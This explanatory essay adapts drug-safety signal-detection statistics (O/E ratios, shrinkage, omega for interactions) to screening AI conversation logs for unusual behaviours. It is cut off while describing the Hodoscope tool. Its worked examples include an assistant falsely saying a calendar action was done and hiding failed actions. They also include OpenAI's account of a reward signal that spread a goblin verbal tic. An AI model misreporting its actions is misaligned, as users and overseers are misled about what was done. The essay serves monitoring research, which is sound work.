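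The choice of classifier can greatly change the totals. Akpinar and colleagues tried a simple statistical classifier, a language model, and a cascade in which the language model checked only the replies the simple classifier had flagged. On the same 6,237 replies, the simple classifier flagged 37.8%, the language model 21.5% and the cascade 14.9%. A setting with 1,000 such replies would therefore have an expected count of 378, 215 or 149, depending on the classifier. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is puzzling because the cascade is supposed to keep only replies that the language model confirms.

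Clio lets an analyst find groups without choosing categories first. It works as follows:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Tamkin and colleagues call each such attribute a facet.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A standard procedure called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters.
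4. A language model names and describes each cluster, and then arranges the clusters into broader groups.
5. For general research, the program discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any that reveal private information.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers also calculated how much more common a language was in each cluster than in the whole sample. If 6% of a cluster's conversations were in Japanese, compared with 2% of the whole sample, the ratio would be 3. This is the same as the O/E ratio, with language as the setting and the cluster as the label.

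Clusters are less suitable for finding pairs of behaviours because Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster per question. Two clusters from the same question can therefore never appear in the same conversation, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that 10% of conversations cover several topics. The wording of a question can also make the model report behaviour that did not happen. If the question asks what the assistant did wrong and does not allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures apply to topics and not to judgements about behaviour. To measure how common something is, it recommends classifiers with fixed categories.

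Labels can also come from inside a language model. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that turns x into another list, z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then uses z to build an approximation of x, written x̂. One common version learns by making this sum as small as possible:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

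The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second term adds up the sizes of the numbers in z and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Each position in z is called a feature. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in several languages. To name a feature, researchers show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and others that don't, and ask what the first group has in common.

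Features are generally worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept already specified. Peng and colleagues argue that features are useful for listing concepts nobody thought to specify, which a broad screen has to do. Researchers have already looked for unusual pairs of features in AI transcripts. Features vary in strength, so an analyst must choose a cut-off before counting them, and a lower cut-off raises both O and E.

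### Without a medical dictionary

Drug-safety researchers can state which edition of MedDRA they used, as the antidepressant study did with version 27.1, so another team can look up exactly what each term covered. Clusters have no comparable reference. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, that one topic may be split across several clusters, and that the program merges clusters too small to publish separately.

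Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that even identically trained autoencoders can learn different features. One may have a single feature where another has several, which would spread six joint records across pairs with one or two each. Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, if a general "calendar" feature switches off whenever a specific "failed booking" feature is active, the two never occur together, even though every failed booking concerns a calendar.

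Suvorikova and colleagues propose a way to match features between two autoencoders. It divides each feature's activity among its closest counterparts, perhaps 70% to one and 30% to another, much as an analyst might convert old diagnosis codes to new ones. The result depends on how closeness is defined. Two features can push the model's internal numbers in the same direction without ever being active on the same text, or be active on the same text but push in different directions. The method doesn't compare the features' names, and a changed name may send reviewers looking for the wrong thing even though the feature's counts stay the same.

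The closest substitute for a medical dictionary is probably a set of written definitions with examples that people have labelled. Akpinar and colleagues fixed their definitions before building any classifier, and a human annotator then checked 2,959 labels on 644 replies. The language model agreed with the annotator on 83% to 99% of labels, depending on the behaviour. Because there was only one annotator, the test can't show whether a second person would read the definitions the same way.

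Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording every interaction between an expert and an AI system in the same eight fields, including the task, the system's conclusion and whether the expert rejected it. He likens this to cholesterol testing, where researchers could not reliably compare results until more than 500 laboratories adopted a common reference method. But in his scheme a language model fills in most of the fields, and it may share the faults of the model it evaluates. The expert's rejection comes from a person and is the closest thing in such a log to a spontaneous report in drug safety.

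### When two labels share an error

Random classification errors tend to hide associations. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of records without a certain tool and 0.3% of records with it. A classifier that finds every real case but also flags 1% of the other records would give rates of about 1.1% and 1.3%. The proportional reporting ratio would drop from 3 to about 1.2.

Errors with a common cause can create false associations. Suppose 5% of the records in a log of 1,000,000 are long. Two classifiers are meant to detect different behaviours, neither of which ever occurs. Each classifier wrongly flags 20% of the long records and none of the short ones, and their errors are independent within the long records.

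- Each classifier flags 20% of 50,000 records, which is 10,000.
- E is 10,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 100.
- O is 20% of 20% of 50,000, which is 2,000.
- O/E is 20, although there is no real link.

Shrinkage makes almost no difference here, since the lower limit of the IC is about 4.2. More accurate classifiers would produce just as strong a false association, based on fewer records. If each classifier wrongly flagged 2% of long records instead of 20%, O and E would both be 100 times smaller, and the ratio would still be 20, because it equals 1 divided by the share of records that are long.

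Stratifying by length removes the association in this example. Among the long records, E is 10,000 × 10,000 / 50,000 = 2,000, the same as O. But the analyst has to know that length is the cause. If both classifiers made errors on the same passages, they would flag the same 10,000 records, and O/E would still be 5 among the long records.

Epidemiologists call this dependent misclassification. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines errors as independent if, among people with the same true status and characteristics, the probability of any two classifications occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. The errors in the example meet that definition only once the analyst accounts for length. A Swiss survey, *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, acknowledges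 the same risk because people rated both their own work-life conflict and their own health. It suggests that separate sources of information would have reduced it.

This is possible in a log when one half of the pair is a setting, because the software records the setting and only the behaviour comes from a classifier. The association can still be false if the setting affects the classifier's errors. If a chatty personality option made half of its conversations long, the classifier in the example would flag 10% of all conversations with that option, compared with 1% of the whole log, giving an O/E of 10.

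Classifiers can wrongly flag particular kinds of text. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Akpinar and colleagues found that a language model often flagged companion chatbots for claiming to have a body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained role-play actions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken fiction for a real claim. If it had, role-play settings would appear strongly associated with a behaviour that hardly ever occurred.

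### Reading the flagged records

An analyst who read even twenty of the 2,000 joint records in the example would see that neither behaviour was present. In drug safety, reviewers routinely read the reports behind a high ratio. But chat logs may contain medical, legal and business secrets that users never meant to report, so companies restrict access. At Anthropic, a few authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three outside studies that each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to analyse about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals.

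Minimum group sizes protect users but also hide rare combinations. The IC rule can flag a pair with only three records, but a privacy threshold might remove that pair before anyone sees it. The threshold also applies to the overlap between two clusters, which is the observed count, when it contains only a few users. Removing the count may not hide it, because someone who knows the totals and the other three cells can recover it by subtraction. Anthropic accepts this possibility unless the recovered count reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

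Analysts can test their labels on public or artificial conversations instead, as Akpinar and colleagues recommend. Anthropic had its outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use than WildChat. Anthropic removed the results for one question from a study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

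## How is an unusual combination of three things measured?

The comparisons so far have involved two things at a time, but some harms occur mainly when two conditions are present together. Cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol, left the world market in 2001 after some patients died of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that other statins can also cause. Of the 31 people reported to have died while taking it, 12 had also been taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, according to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*.

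Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*, give the counts in the World Health Organization's database up to the end of 2004:

| Drugs on the report | Reports | With rhabdomyolysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 3.2 million | about 3,100 | 0.1% |
| Gemfibrozil only | 5,325 | 220 | 4% |
| Cerivastatin only | 7,750 | 1,938 | 25% |
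| Both | 1,431 | 1,084 | 76% |

Suling and Pigeot use this pair to illustrate a risk that exists only when patients take two drugs together. The counts don't quite fit, because cerivastatin had a very high share even without gemfibrozil. Some of those patients may have taken gemfibrozil without anyone recording it, which would make cerivastatin alone look worse than it was.

### What a two-way table misses

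A two-way table for gemfibrozil and rhabdomyolysis has 1,304 reports, compared with an expected 13, so the pair would certainly be flagged. But 1,084 of those reports also mention cerivastatin, which a two-way table can't show.

If the combination is rare, two-way tables can miss the harm. Suppose settings A and B each appear in 100,000 of a log's 1,000,000 records, and they appear together in 1,000. A behaviour occurs in 1% of the records with both settings and 0.1% of all others. Settings A and B then each have 109 records with the behaviour against an expected 101, a difference well within chance. The excess is clear only when the records with both settings are counted separately, because they contain 10 cases against the one expected from the general rate.

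### Adding risks or multiplying them

The expected count is harder to determine when each setting affects the behaviour on its own. In the next example, setting A is a calendar tool, setting B is a cheerful personality option, and the behaviour is falsely saying that an action was done.

| Settings | Records | With the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 790,000 | 790 | 0.1% |
| Calendar tool only | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
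| Cheerful option only | 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% |
| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The joint rate can be predicted by adding the separate risks or by multiplying them. The tool adds 0.2 percentage points to the background rate of 0.1% and the cheerful option adds 0.3, so the additive prediction is 0.6%, or 60 cases in 10,000 records. The tool triples the background rate and the cheerful option quadruples it, so the multiplicative prediction is 12 times 0.1%, which is 1.2%, or 120 cases. The 100 observed cases are 40 more than the additive prediction and 20 fewer than the multiplicative one.

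If the two settings multiply the background rate by r and s, the predictions differ by (r − 1)(s − 1) times the background rate. Here that is 2 × 3 × 0.1% = 0.6%, or 60 cases. The difference is zero if either setting has no effect alone, as in the example with 1,000 joint records. It grows quickly when both have strong effects.

### The excess over all pairs

DuMouchel and Pregibon extended the gamma-Poisson shrinker to three or more items in 2001. Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2019), in *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, set out the calculation, which goes as follows for the log above:

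1. Calculate the expected count if all three things were independent. The tool and the cheerful option each appear in 11% of records and the behaviour in 0.159%, so this is 1,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.00159, or about 19.
2. Divide the observed 100 by 19, shrink the ratio, and multiply it by 19 again to get a shrunken count. With 100 cases the shrinkage is slight.
3. Calculate a second expected count from a table that keeps the real totals for every pair (tool with option, tool with behaviour, option with behaviour) but has no further association among the three. This comes to about 111.
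4. Subtract the second expected count from the shrunken count. The result is called EXCESS2.

The observed count of 100 is about five times what independence predicts, but the associations between pairs account for all of the excess. The method, which belongs to the multiplicative family, predicts 111 from the pairs, so EXCESS2 is about −11. The prediction is 111 instead of 120 because the pair totals include the 100 joint cases, which pull it towards the observed count.

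The calculation treats all three items alike, so it also works for one drug with two events or for three behaviours with no setting.

### Omega

Norén and colleagues chose the additive scale for their measure, omega (Ω). They assume that each drug adds its own risk to the background risk. Spontaneous reports don't reveal how many people took a drug, so the method uses odds, meaning the number of reports with the reaction divided by the number without it. If the drugs leave the rate of all other reactions unchanged, these odds are proportional to the risk, and an analyst can add them:

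expected joint odds = odds with drug 1 only + odds with drug 2 only − odds with neither

The analyst converts these odds back to a share, odds / (1 + odds), and multiplies by the number of joint reports to get E. If a drug's odds are below the background, the method uses the background odds instead, so that an apparently protective drug can't lower the expected count. Omega then has the same half-record shrinkage as the IC:

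Ω = log2 [ (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5) ]

For the log, E is 60 and omega is 0.73. Its lower limit is about 0.44, which is above the usual threshold of 0. A log also contains the uneventful records, so its owner could add the rates directly, which gives almost the same answer for a rare behaviour. On the multiplicative scale, the expected count is 120, and the observed count of 100 is close enough that the difference could be chance.

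Under omega, 27% of the reports listing both cerivastatin and gemfibrozil would be expected to include rhabdomyolysis, or 391 reports. The database had 1,084, and omega is 1.47. Multiplying the odds instead gives an expected share of 94%, or about 1,340 reports, which makes a well-established interaction look like a deficit. Rhabdomyolysis is so rare in other reports that gemfibrozil multiplies its odds by about 45 and cerivastatin by about 345. Nearly all the reports listing both drugs would have had to include rhabdomyolysis to exceed the count expected from multiplying the odds.

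Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger (2007), in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database*, found the same problem with cisapride, a heartburn drug, and the antibiotic erythromycin. Taking both can cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Torsades appeared in 0.2 of every 1,000 reports with neither drug, 6.2 with cisapride, 2.7 with erythromycin and 22 with both. The expected rate with both drugs is 8.7 per 1,000 if their separate effects add and 84 if they multiply.

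Thakrar and colleagues tested an additive and a multiplicative model on four known interactions. The additive model detected all four, while the multiplicative model clearly detected one and gave a borderline result for another. Neither gave a false positive on four combinations with no known interaction, but eight examples are too few to establish an error rate. They also note that when both drugs raise the risk, any excess over the product is also an excess over the sum, so they suggest treating a multiplicative excess as a stronger signal.

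### Two cancer drugs, two answers

*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* (Awadallah, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) examined reports in the FDA's database about two drugs for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Of these reports, 353 listed both drugs, 2,774 listed only teclistamab and 19,230 listed only daratumumab. The main measure was the combination's odds ratio divided by the product of the two drugs' separate odds ratios. The researchers call this multiplicative measure Ω, the same name as Norén's additive omega, which they used as a check.

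The expected counts below follow from the study's report counts and odds ratios.

| Event | Observed | Expected by adding | Expected by multiplying | Study's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 57 | 25 | 40 | Excess on both scales |
| Sepsis | 23 | 12 | 26 | Excess by adding only |
| COVID-19 pneumonia | 18 | 6 | 23 | Excess by adding only |
| Fever with a low white-cell count | 26 | 9 | 18 | Excess by adding only |
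| Low antibody levels | 12 | 10 | 106 | Deficit by multiplying only |
| Cytokine release syndrome (an immune overreaction) | 57 | 87 | 198 | Deficit on both scales |

Only 47 of 79 events had the same classification on both scales. Awadallah and colleagues attribute the deficits to reporting habits and differences between patients. For example, many of the combination reports probably came from clinical trials, where investigators may handle an expected reaction differently from doctors in ordinary practice. The deficits don't mean that one drug protects against the other's side effects.

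The expected count depends on the comparison group as well as the scale. Most reports in the full database concern people without cancer, who are less prone to pneumonia. When the researchers compared the drugs only with other reports about myeloma patients, the multiplicative expectation for pneumonia fell from 40 to about 18. The additive expectation also falls to about 18, because each drug's odds of pneumonia are then only 10% to 20% above the background. A fair comparison group can therefore make the choice of scale almost irrelevant. Restricting the comparison to myeloma patients also removed the multiplicative deficit for cytokine release syndrome.

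Neither scale corrects for biased reporting. The researchers chose nausea and fatigue as negative controls because they expected no interaction for either. On the multiplicative scale, nausea still showed an excess and fatigue showed a deficit.

### Which scale suits an AI log?

The additive scale is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to keep two settings apart. Together, 10,000 log records with both the calendar tool and the cheerful option and 10,000 with neither contain 100 + 10 = 110 false statements. If the company could rearrange the same use so that 10,000 records had only the tool and 10,000 had only the cheerful option, there would be 30 + 40 = 70. The 40 avoided cases equal the excess over the additive prediction, provided the settings really cause the difference in rates. Norén and colleagues prefer this scale for a similar reason, since it shows whether the total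 number of cases depends on how often people take the drugs together.

Questions about mechanism are different because risks can multiply in ordinary processes. Suppose that actions normally fail 1% of the time and the assistant hides 10% of failures, which gives the background rate of 0.1%. If the calendar tool raises the failure rate to 3% and the cheerful option raises the share of hidden failures to 40%, the joint rate is 3% × 40% = 1.2%, even though neither setting changes the other's effect. An engineer who saw 1.0% would then have no reason to look for a special fault in the combination. If the settings instead produce false statements by separate routes, their risks add, and a rate of 1.0% would need an explanation.

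The additive scale seems better for a first screen because it is less likely to miss a harmful combination, although it will also flag many combinations in which the factors' separate effects simply multiply. Norén and colleagues advise against showing reviewers omega alone, and seeing the four separate rates would help an engineer judge which process is plausible.

A simpler rule flags a combination whenever its ratio is higher than that of either drug alone, but this would also flag two drugs whose risks just add together. In *Verification of the "Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores"* (Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2021), one version of this rule flagged 2,112 of 3,924 drug pairs reported with a severe skin reaction and omega flagged 712, but nobody knows how many pairs in either set are real interactions.

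### More triples than records

The number of possible triples grows much faster than the number of pairs. The first section's database has 240 million drug-event pairs and about 1.8 trillion combinations of two drugs and an event. The numbers can be even larger for AI transcripts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for pairs of features that occur together in text, but not triples. A set of 61,521 labelled features has about 1.9 billion pairs and 39 trillion triples.

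Suppose each record contains 50 of those features, and therefore 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A log would need about 4.6 million records to average three per pair, and about 6 billion to average three per triple. With 1,000,000 records, the average triple has an expected count of about 0.0005. Even a triple 100 times as common as expected would almost never reach the three records that the half-record rule requires.

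Jung and Jung (2024) measured how this affects omega in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*. Omega and a related chi-square statistic did best of the six methods tested in most of their scenarios. But when 10,000 joint reports included an average of 1.5 cases, omega detected fewer than 10% of real interactions. With an average of six cases, it detected between 21% and 58%, depending on the drugs' separate effects, and with about 51, it detected at least 93%.

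Repeated records can also raise the scores of many triples at once. Norén and colleagues screened the whole WHO database and flagged 14,927 combinations of two drugs and a reaction. Ten of the 20 highest scores came from one series of 25 reports of strabismus (a squint), which all listed the same five drugs and so produced ten drug pairs. Another three involved cerivastatin and gemfibrozil with other complaints, and the researchers traced these to about 600 very similar reports from one law firm. A script that repeats one conversation in an AI log would likewise raise the scores for every pair of settings it used.

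Another top result was useful, although it was not an interaction. The database linked celecoxib, a painkiller, and citalopram, an antidepressant, to "drug abuse". The original reports described pharmacies giving patients one drug instead of the other because the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, are similar.

A computer can avoid scoring most triples. A triple can't appear in more records than its rarest pair, so a program that requires at least three records per triple can skip any triple containing a pair with fewer than three. Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi describe this technique, the apriori algorithm, as a way to reduce the number of calculations. It saves computing time but doesn't make rare triples easier to detect. Restricting the list of settings and behaviours helps more. 40 settings and 100 behaviour labels form only 78,000 combinations of two settings and a behaviour, but the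 screen can't find a behaviour that isn't on the list.

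## What have comparisons of this kind found in AI transcripts?

Researchers have calculated O/E ratios on AI transcripts several times, usually under another name. Two examples, described in the section on labels, are the study of pairs of harmful behaviours in chatbot replies and Anthropic's comparison of languages between clusters of conversations. But no published study seems to have run the full drug-safety method on an AI log, with an expected count for every pair, shrinkage, a threshold, and controls to measure the errors.

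Log analysts usually start from a behaviour they already suspect. Dubois and colleagues also suggest giving a language model transcripts and asking open questions, such as whether an agent always calls its tools in the same order, or what changed after a certain date. A good answer depends on knowing what was normal before, and an expected count provides that.

Work on AI incidents has borrowed more, though from public health in general. Abraham and colleagues propose a model that estimates how long reports lag behind events and uses Google search trends to separate a real rise in incidents from a rise in publicity. Telling the two apart is a familiar problem with drug reports.

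### Behaviours that share a step

The closest published use of O/E on the actions of AI agents is in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to describe the "personalities" of 80 models from 27,803 published benchmark runs. A language model read all 947,383 steps (a step is one output of the agent, with any tool calls), picked out up to three short quotes from each, and sorted the quotes into ten groups of behaviour. For each of the 45 pairs of groups, the researchers measured how often the two behaviours shared a step relative to chance. This measure, which they call lift, is the O/E ratio without shrinkage.

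The average run has only about 34 steps, so the counts behind each ratio are tiny. If two behaviours each occur in three of 34 steps, E is 0.26, and a single shared step gives a ratio of almost 4. To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues split each model's runs on a task into two random halves and kept a measure only if the halves agreed closely. A measure also had to be consistent across tasks and differ between models. Of 318 measures, many of them about word use or timing, 79 passed. This filtering makes sense for describing a model's habits, but it would discard a fault that appeared in only two or three runs, which a safety screen ought to find.

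The limit of three quotes also distorts the baseline. Suppose every step received exactly two different labels, chosen at random from ten equally common ones. Each label would appear in 20% of steps, so if labels were independent, any given pair would appear together in 4% of steps. The pair would actually appear in 1 in 45 steps, or 2.2%, giving an O/E of 0.56. Steps in the study had 1.97 quotes on average, so the limit probably lowered the study's ratios too. The owner of a log could avoid this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each behaviour.

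Before comparing models, the researchers removed the effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They fitted this equation to each measure:

value = overall mean + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

They then subtracted the task and harness effects, but not the model effect. The equation still has to include the model effect. Otherwise, the estimated effect of a harness that mostly runs one model would include that model's typical behaviour, and subtracting it would hide that behaviour. Drug researchers had a similar problem with tisagenlecleucel, where a narrower comparison group may have hidden a real excess of anaemia.

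### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI made a much simpler comparison on live traffic in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those two words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which gives O/E ratios of 2.75 and 1.52 with the earlier period as the baseline. The figures did not especially alarm OpenAI at the time. The stricter threshold suggested earlier for very large logs, which requires good evidence that something has at least doubled, would probably have flagged "goblin"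 but not "gremlin".

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts compared the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. One of these, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 66.7 / 2.5 | 26.7 |
| Highest possible O/E | 100 / 2.5 | 40 |
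| IC before shrinkage | log2 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) | 78 |

The PRR is almost three times the O/E ratio because Nerdy's own goblins make up most of the total used to calculate the expected count. The PRR can cause confusion here because some authors reverse it. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines it as the drug's share of the reports of an event, divided by its share of the reports of other events. For the goblins, this version would give about 27, because Nerdy's share of the responses without a goblin is about 2.5%. The reporting odds ratio is the same in both directions.

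All these figures mix two units, because the 66.7% is a share of mentions and the 2.5% is a share of responses, and one response can mention goblins several times. If the Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins did so three times on average, and other responses that mentioned them did so only once, Nerdy would account for 40% of the responses that mentioned goblins. O/E would then be 16 and the PRR 26. OpenAI gives only percentages, so no one else can calculate an interval, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if there were only 30 mentions, each in a separate response and 20 of them under Nerdy, the IC would be 4.0 with a lower limit of 3.3.

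Confounding is harder to rule out. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the instruction to be playful would presumably produce some mentions of creatures by itself. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT, but the people who chose the nerdy personality could still differ from other users.

The better evidence came from the training records. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creatures. If creatures made no difference to the score, this would happen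 in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1% of the time. Since the compared outputs were for the same task, a difference in topics can't explain the result.

OpenAI then checked whether the habit had spread beyond Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A comparison between personalities would not show such a rise. If goblins became ten times as common under every personality, Nerdy's O/E would stay at 26.7. Only a comparison with an earlier period would show the change.

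OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in March 2026, and one version of GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had the option, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy left out of the comparison. GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause, and the example answers it was trained on contained many goblins and gremlins. Reusing a model's own outputs as training examples can preserve a habit after the original reward is removed.

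The main difference from a drug-safety screen is that OpenAI began by counting two words that someone had happened to notice, whereas a screen would count every word under every personality. With 50,000 words and ten personalities, that is 500,000 pairs, which a computer can count easily. A screen would probably have flagged "goblin" under Nerdy, but also many words to be expected from the instructions, such as "philosophy", and a reviewer would still have had to pick out "goblin" as strange. Single words are also imperfect labels for a habit. OpenAI later found that this habit included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

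### Searching for unusual pairs of features

A search of every pair is possible when the labels come from a sparse autoencoder, which marks thousands of features in each text automatically. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues used 61,521 features from one language model to analyse text from any source. They counted a feature as present if it was active anywhere in the text, and scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

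NPMI = log2 [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ] / −log2 P(i, j)

The numerator is the IC before shrinkage. The denominator is the largest possible IC for a pair that occurs together this often, so the score can't exceed 1. Two features score 1 if they always occur together and 0 if they are independent.

Dividing in this way doesn't protect against small counts. The next table compares NPMI with the shrunken IC.

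| Records in all | With i | With j | With both | NPMI | Shrunken IC | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 400,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 60 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The two halves of the pair in the first row occurred together once and never apart, so the pair gets the maximum NPMI, but the IC rule would not flag it. The last row pairs the calendar tool with the false claim that an action was done. The IC rule flags that pair easily, but its NPMI is only 0.12 because each half mostly occurs without the other. Jiang and colleagues used thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, which would miss it. Those thresholds might also have missed the pair of Nerdy and "goblin", which would score about 0.45 if one ChatGPT response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin.

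The researchers removed very rare and very common features because these may have distorted the NPMI, according to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project. In one analysis of 1,000 prompts, described in the later paper's appendix, each feature had to be active in more than 1% of the texts. With that rule and an NPMI threshold of 0.5, two features active in 11 texts each would have to share at least three texts to be flagged, and the IC rule would flag such a pair too. But a 1% minimum would remove the false-claim label from the calendar example, because only 0.2% of the records have it.

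Most pairs of strongly associated features are uninteresting, like "dog" and "pet". The program therefore kept only pairs whose names had different meanings, and a language model removed features that only described grammar or formatting. People still had to read the texts, because many of the remaining pairs had poor names or came from a single word that activated both features.

To test the method, the researchers planted 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. One set was in Croatian with many emojis, another explained the rules of baseball in slang, and a third gave conservative views on economics in an academic tone. The search recovered the planted pairs of features. A shrunken IC should find them too. Two features active in all ten planted texts and nowhere else would occur together 10 times against an expected 0.1, which puts the lower limit of the IC at about 3.1.

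For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the texts to a language model and asked for up to ten surprising correlations. Its answers changed when they shuffled the texts. In a larger test they split 10,000 texts into ten batches and counted the batches in which the language model found each planted pair:

| Planted pair | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
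| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The feature search found relevant pairs even when only 0.1% of the texts were artificial. However, it passed the test if those pairs appeared anywhere in its list of candidates, and when few of the texts were artificial, most of the list was irrelevant. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their language model, and newer models may well do better.

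The search also depends on the autoencoder having the right features. When the researchers repeated the first test with a smaller autoencoder of about 16,000 features, the search found none of the planted pairs. The smaller autoencoder often had no feature for one half of a pair. For example, it had no feature named "Croatian" or "Slavic".

Finding a planted pair is easier than finding something useful in real text. In 5,000 answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, the search linked offensive content with storytelling. A language model then labelled the answers for both, and the labels also showed a link, though not a very strong one. Users may ask for stories when they want something offensive, in which case the request would confound the link.

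A more useful result came from the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Here each pair combined a feature of the user's prompt with a feature of the answer, much like a setting and a behaviour label. Among 10,000 examples, mathematical prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model used for comparison had suggested 100 correlations in the same data, but this was not among them.

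Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test what triggered the phrase in Tulu 3 itself. The model often used it for problems that had several parts and a named or unnamed character, sometimes even when the task was to write code. A similar model without this training never used it. An engineer can follow up a flagged pair this way by changing one feature of a prompt and running the model again the same day. Drug researchers can rarely test a pair so directly, because they can't give patients a suspect drug just to see what happens.

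The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for pairs whose NPMI rose with each generation. They found about 70 and studied one further, largely because it interested them. On 185 new role-play prompts, newer models more often described objects as if they were alive, and GPT-5 almost always did. All five models answered the same prompts, so a change in users or topics can't explain the trend. None of these tests used a live log, where users and topics can change.

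### Comparing groups of agents' actions

Both methods so far need a list of labels, whether words or features. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, avoid a fixed list by placing similar actions near each other on a map and comparing how crowded each area is for different groups. Their program, also called Hodoscope, works as follows:

1. It splits each agent's run into single actions, such as one call to a tool.
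2. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out names specific to the project.
3. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the program uses these to place the actions on a flat map.
4. For each group of runs, the program estimates the density of actions at every point.
5. It colours the areas where one group is denser than the others, and a person reads some of the actions there.

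A group can be one model among several on the same benchmark, or one type of task given to the same model. For group g at point p, the score is:

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f_h(p) over all other groups h)

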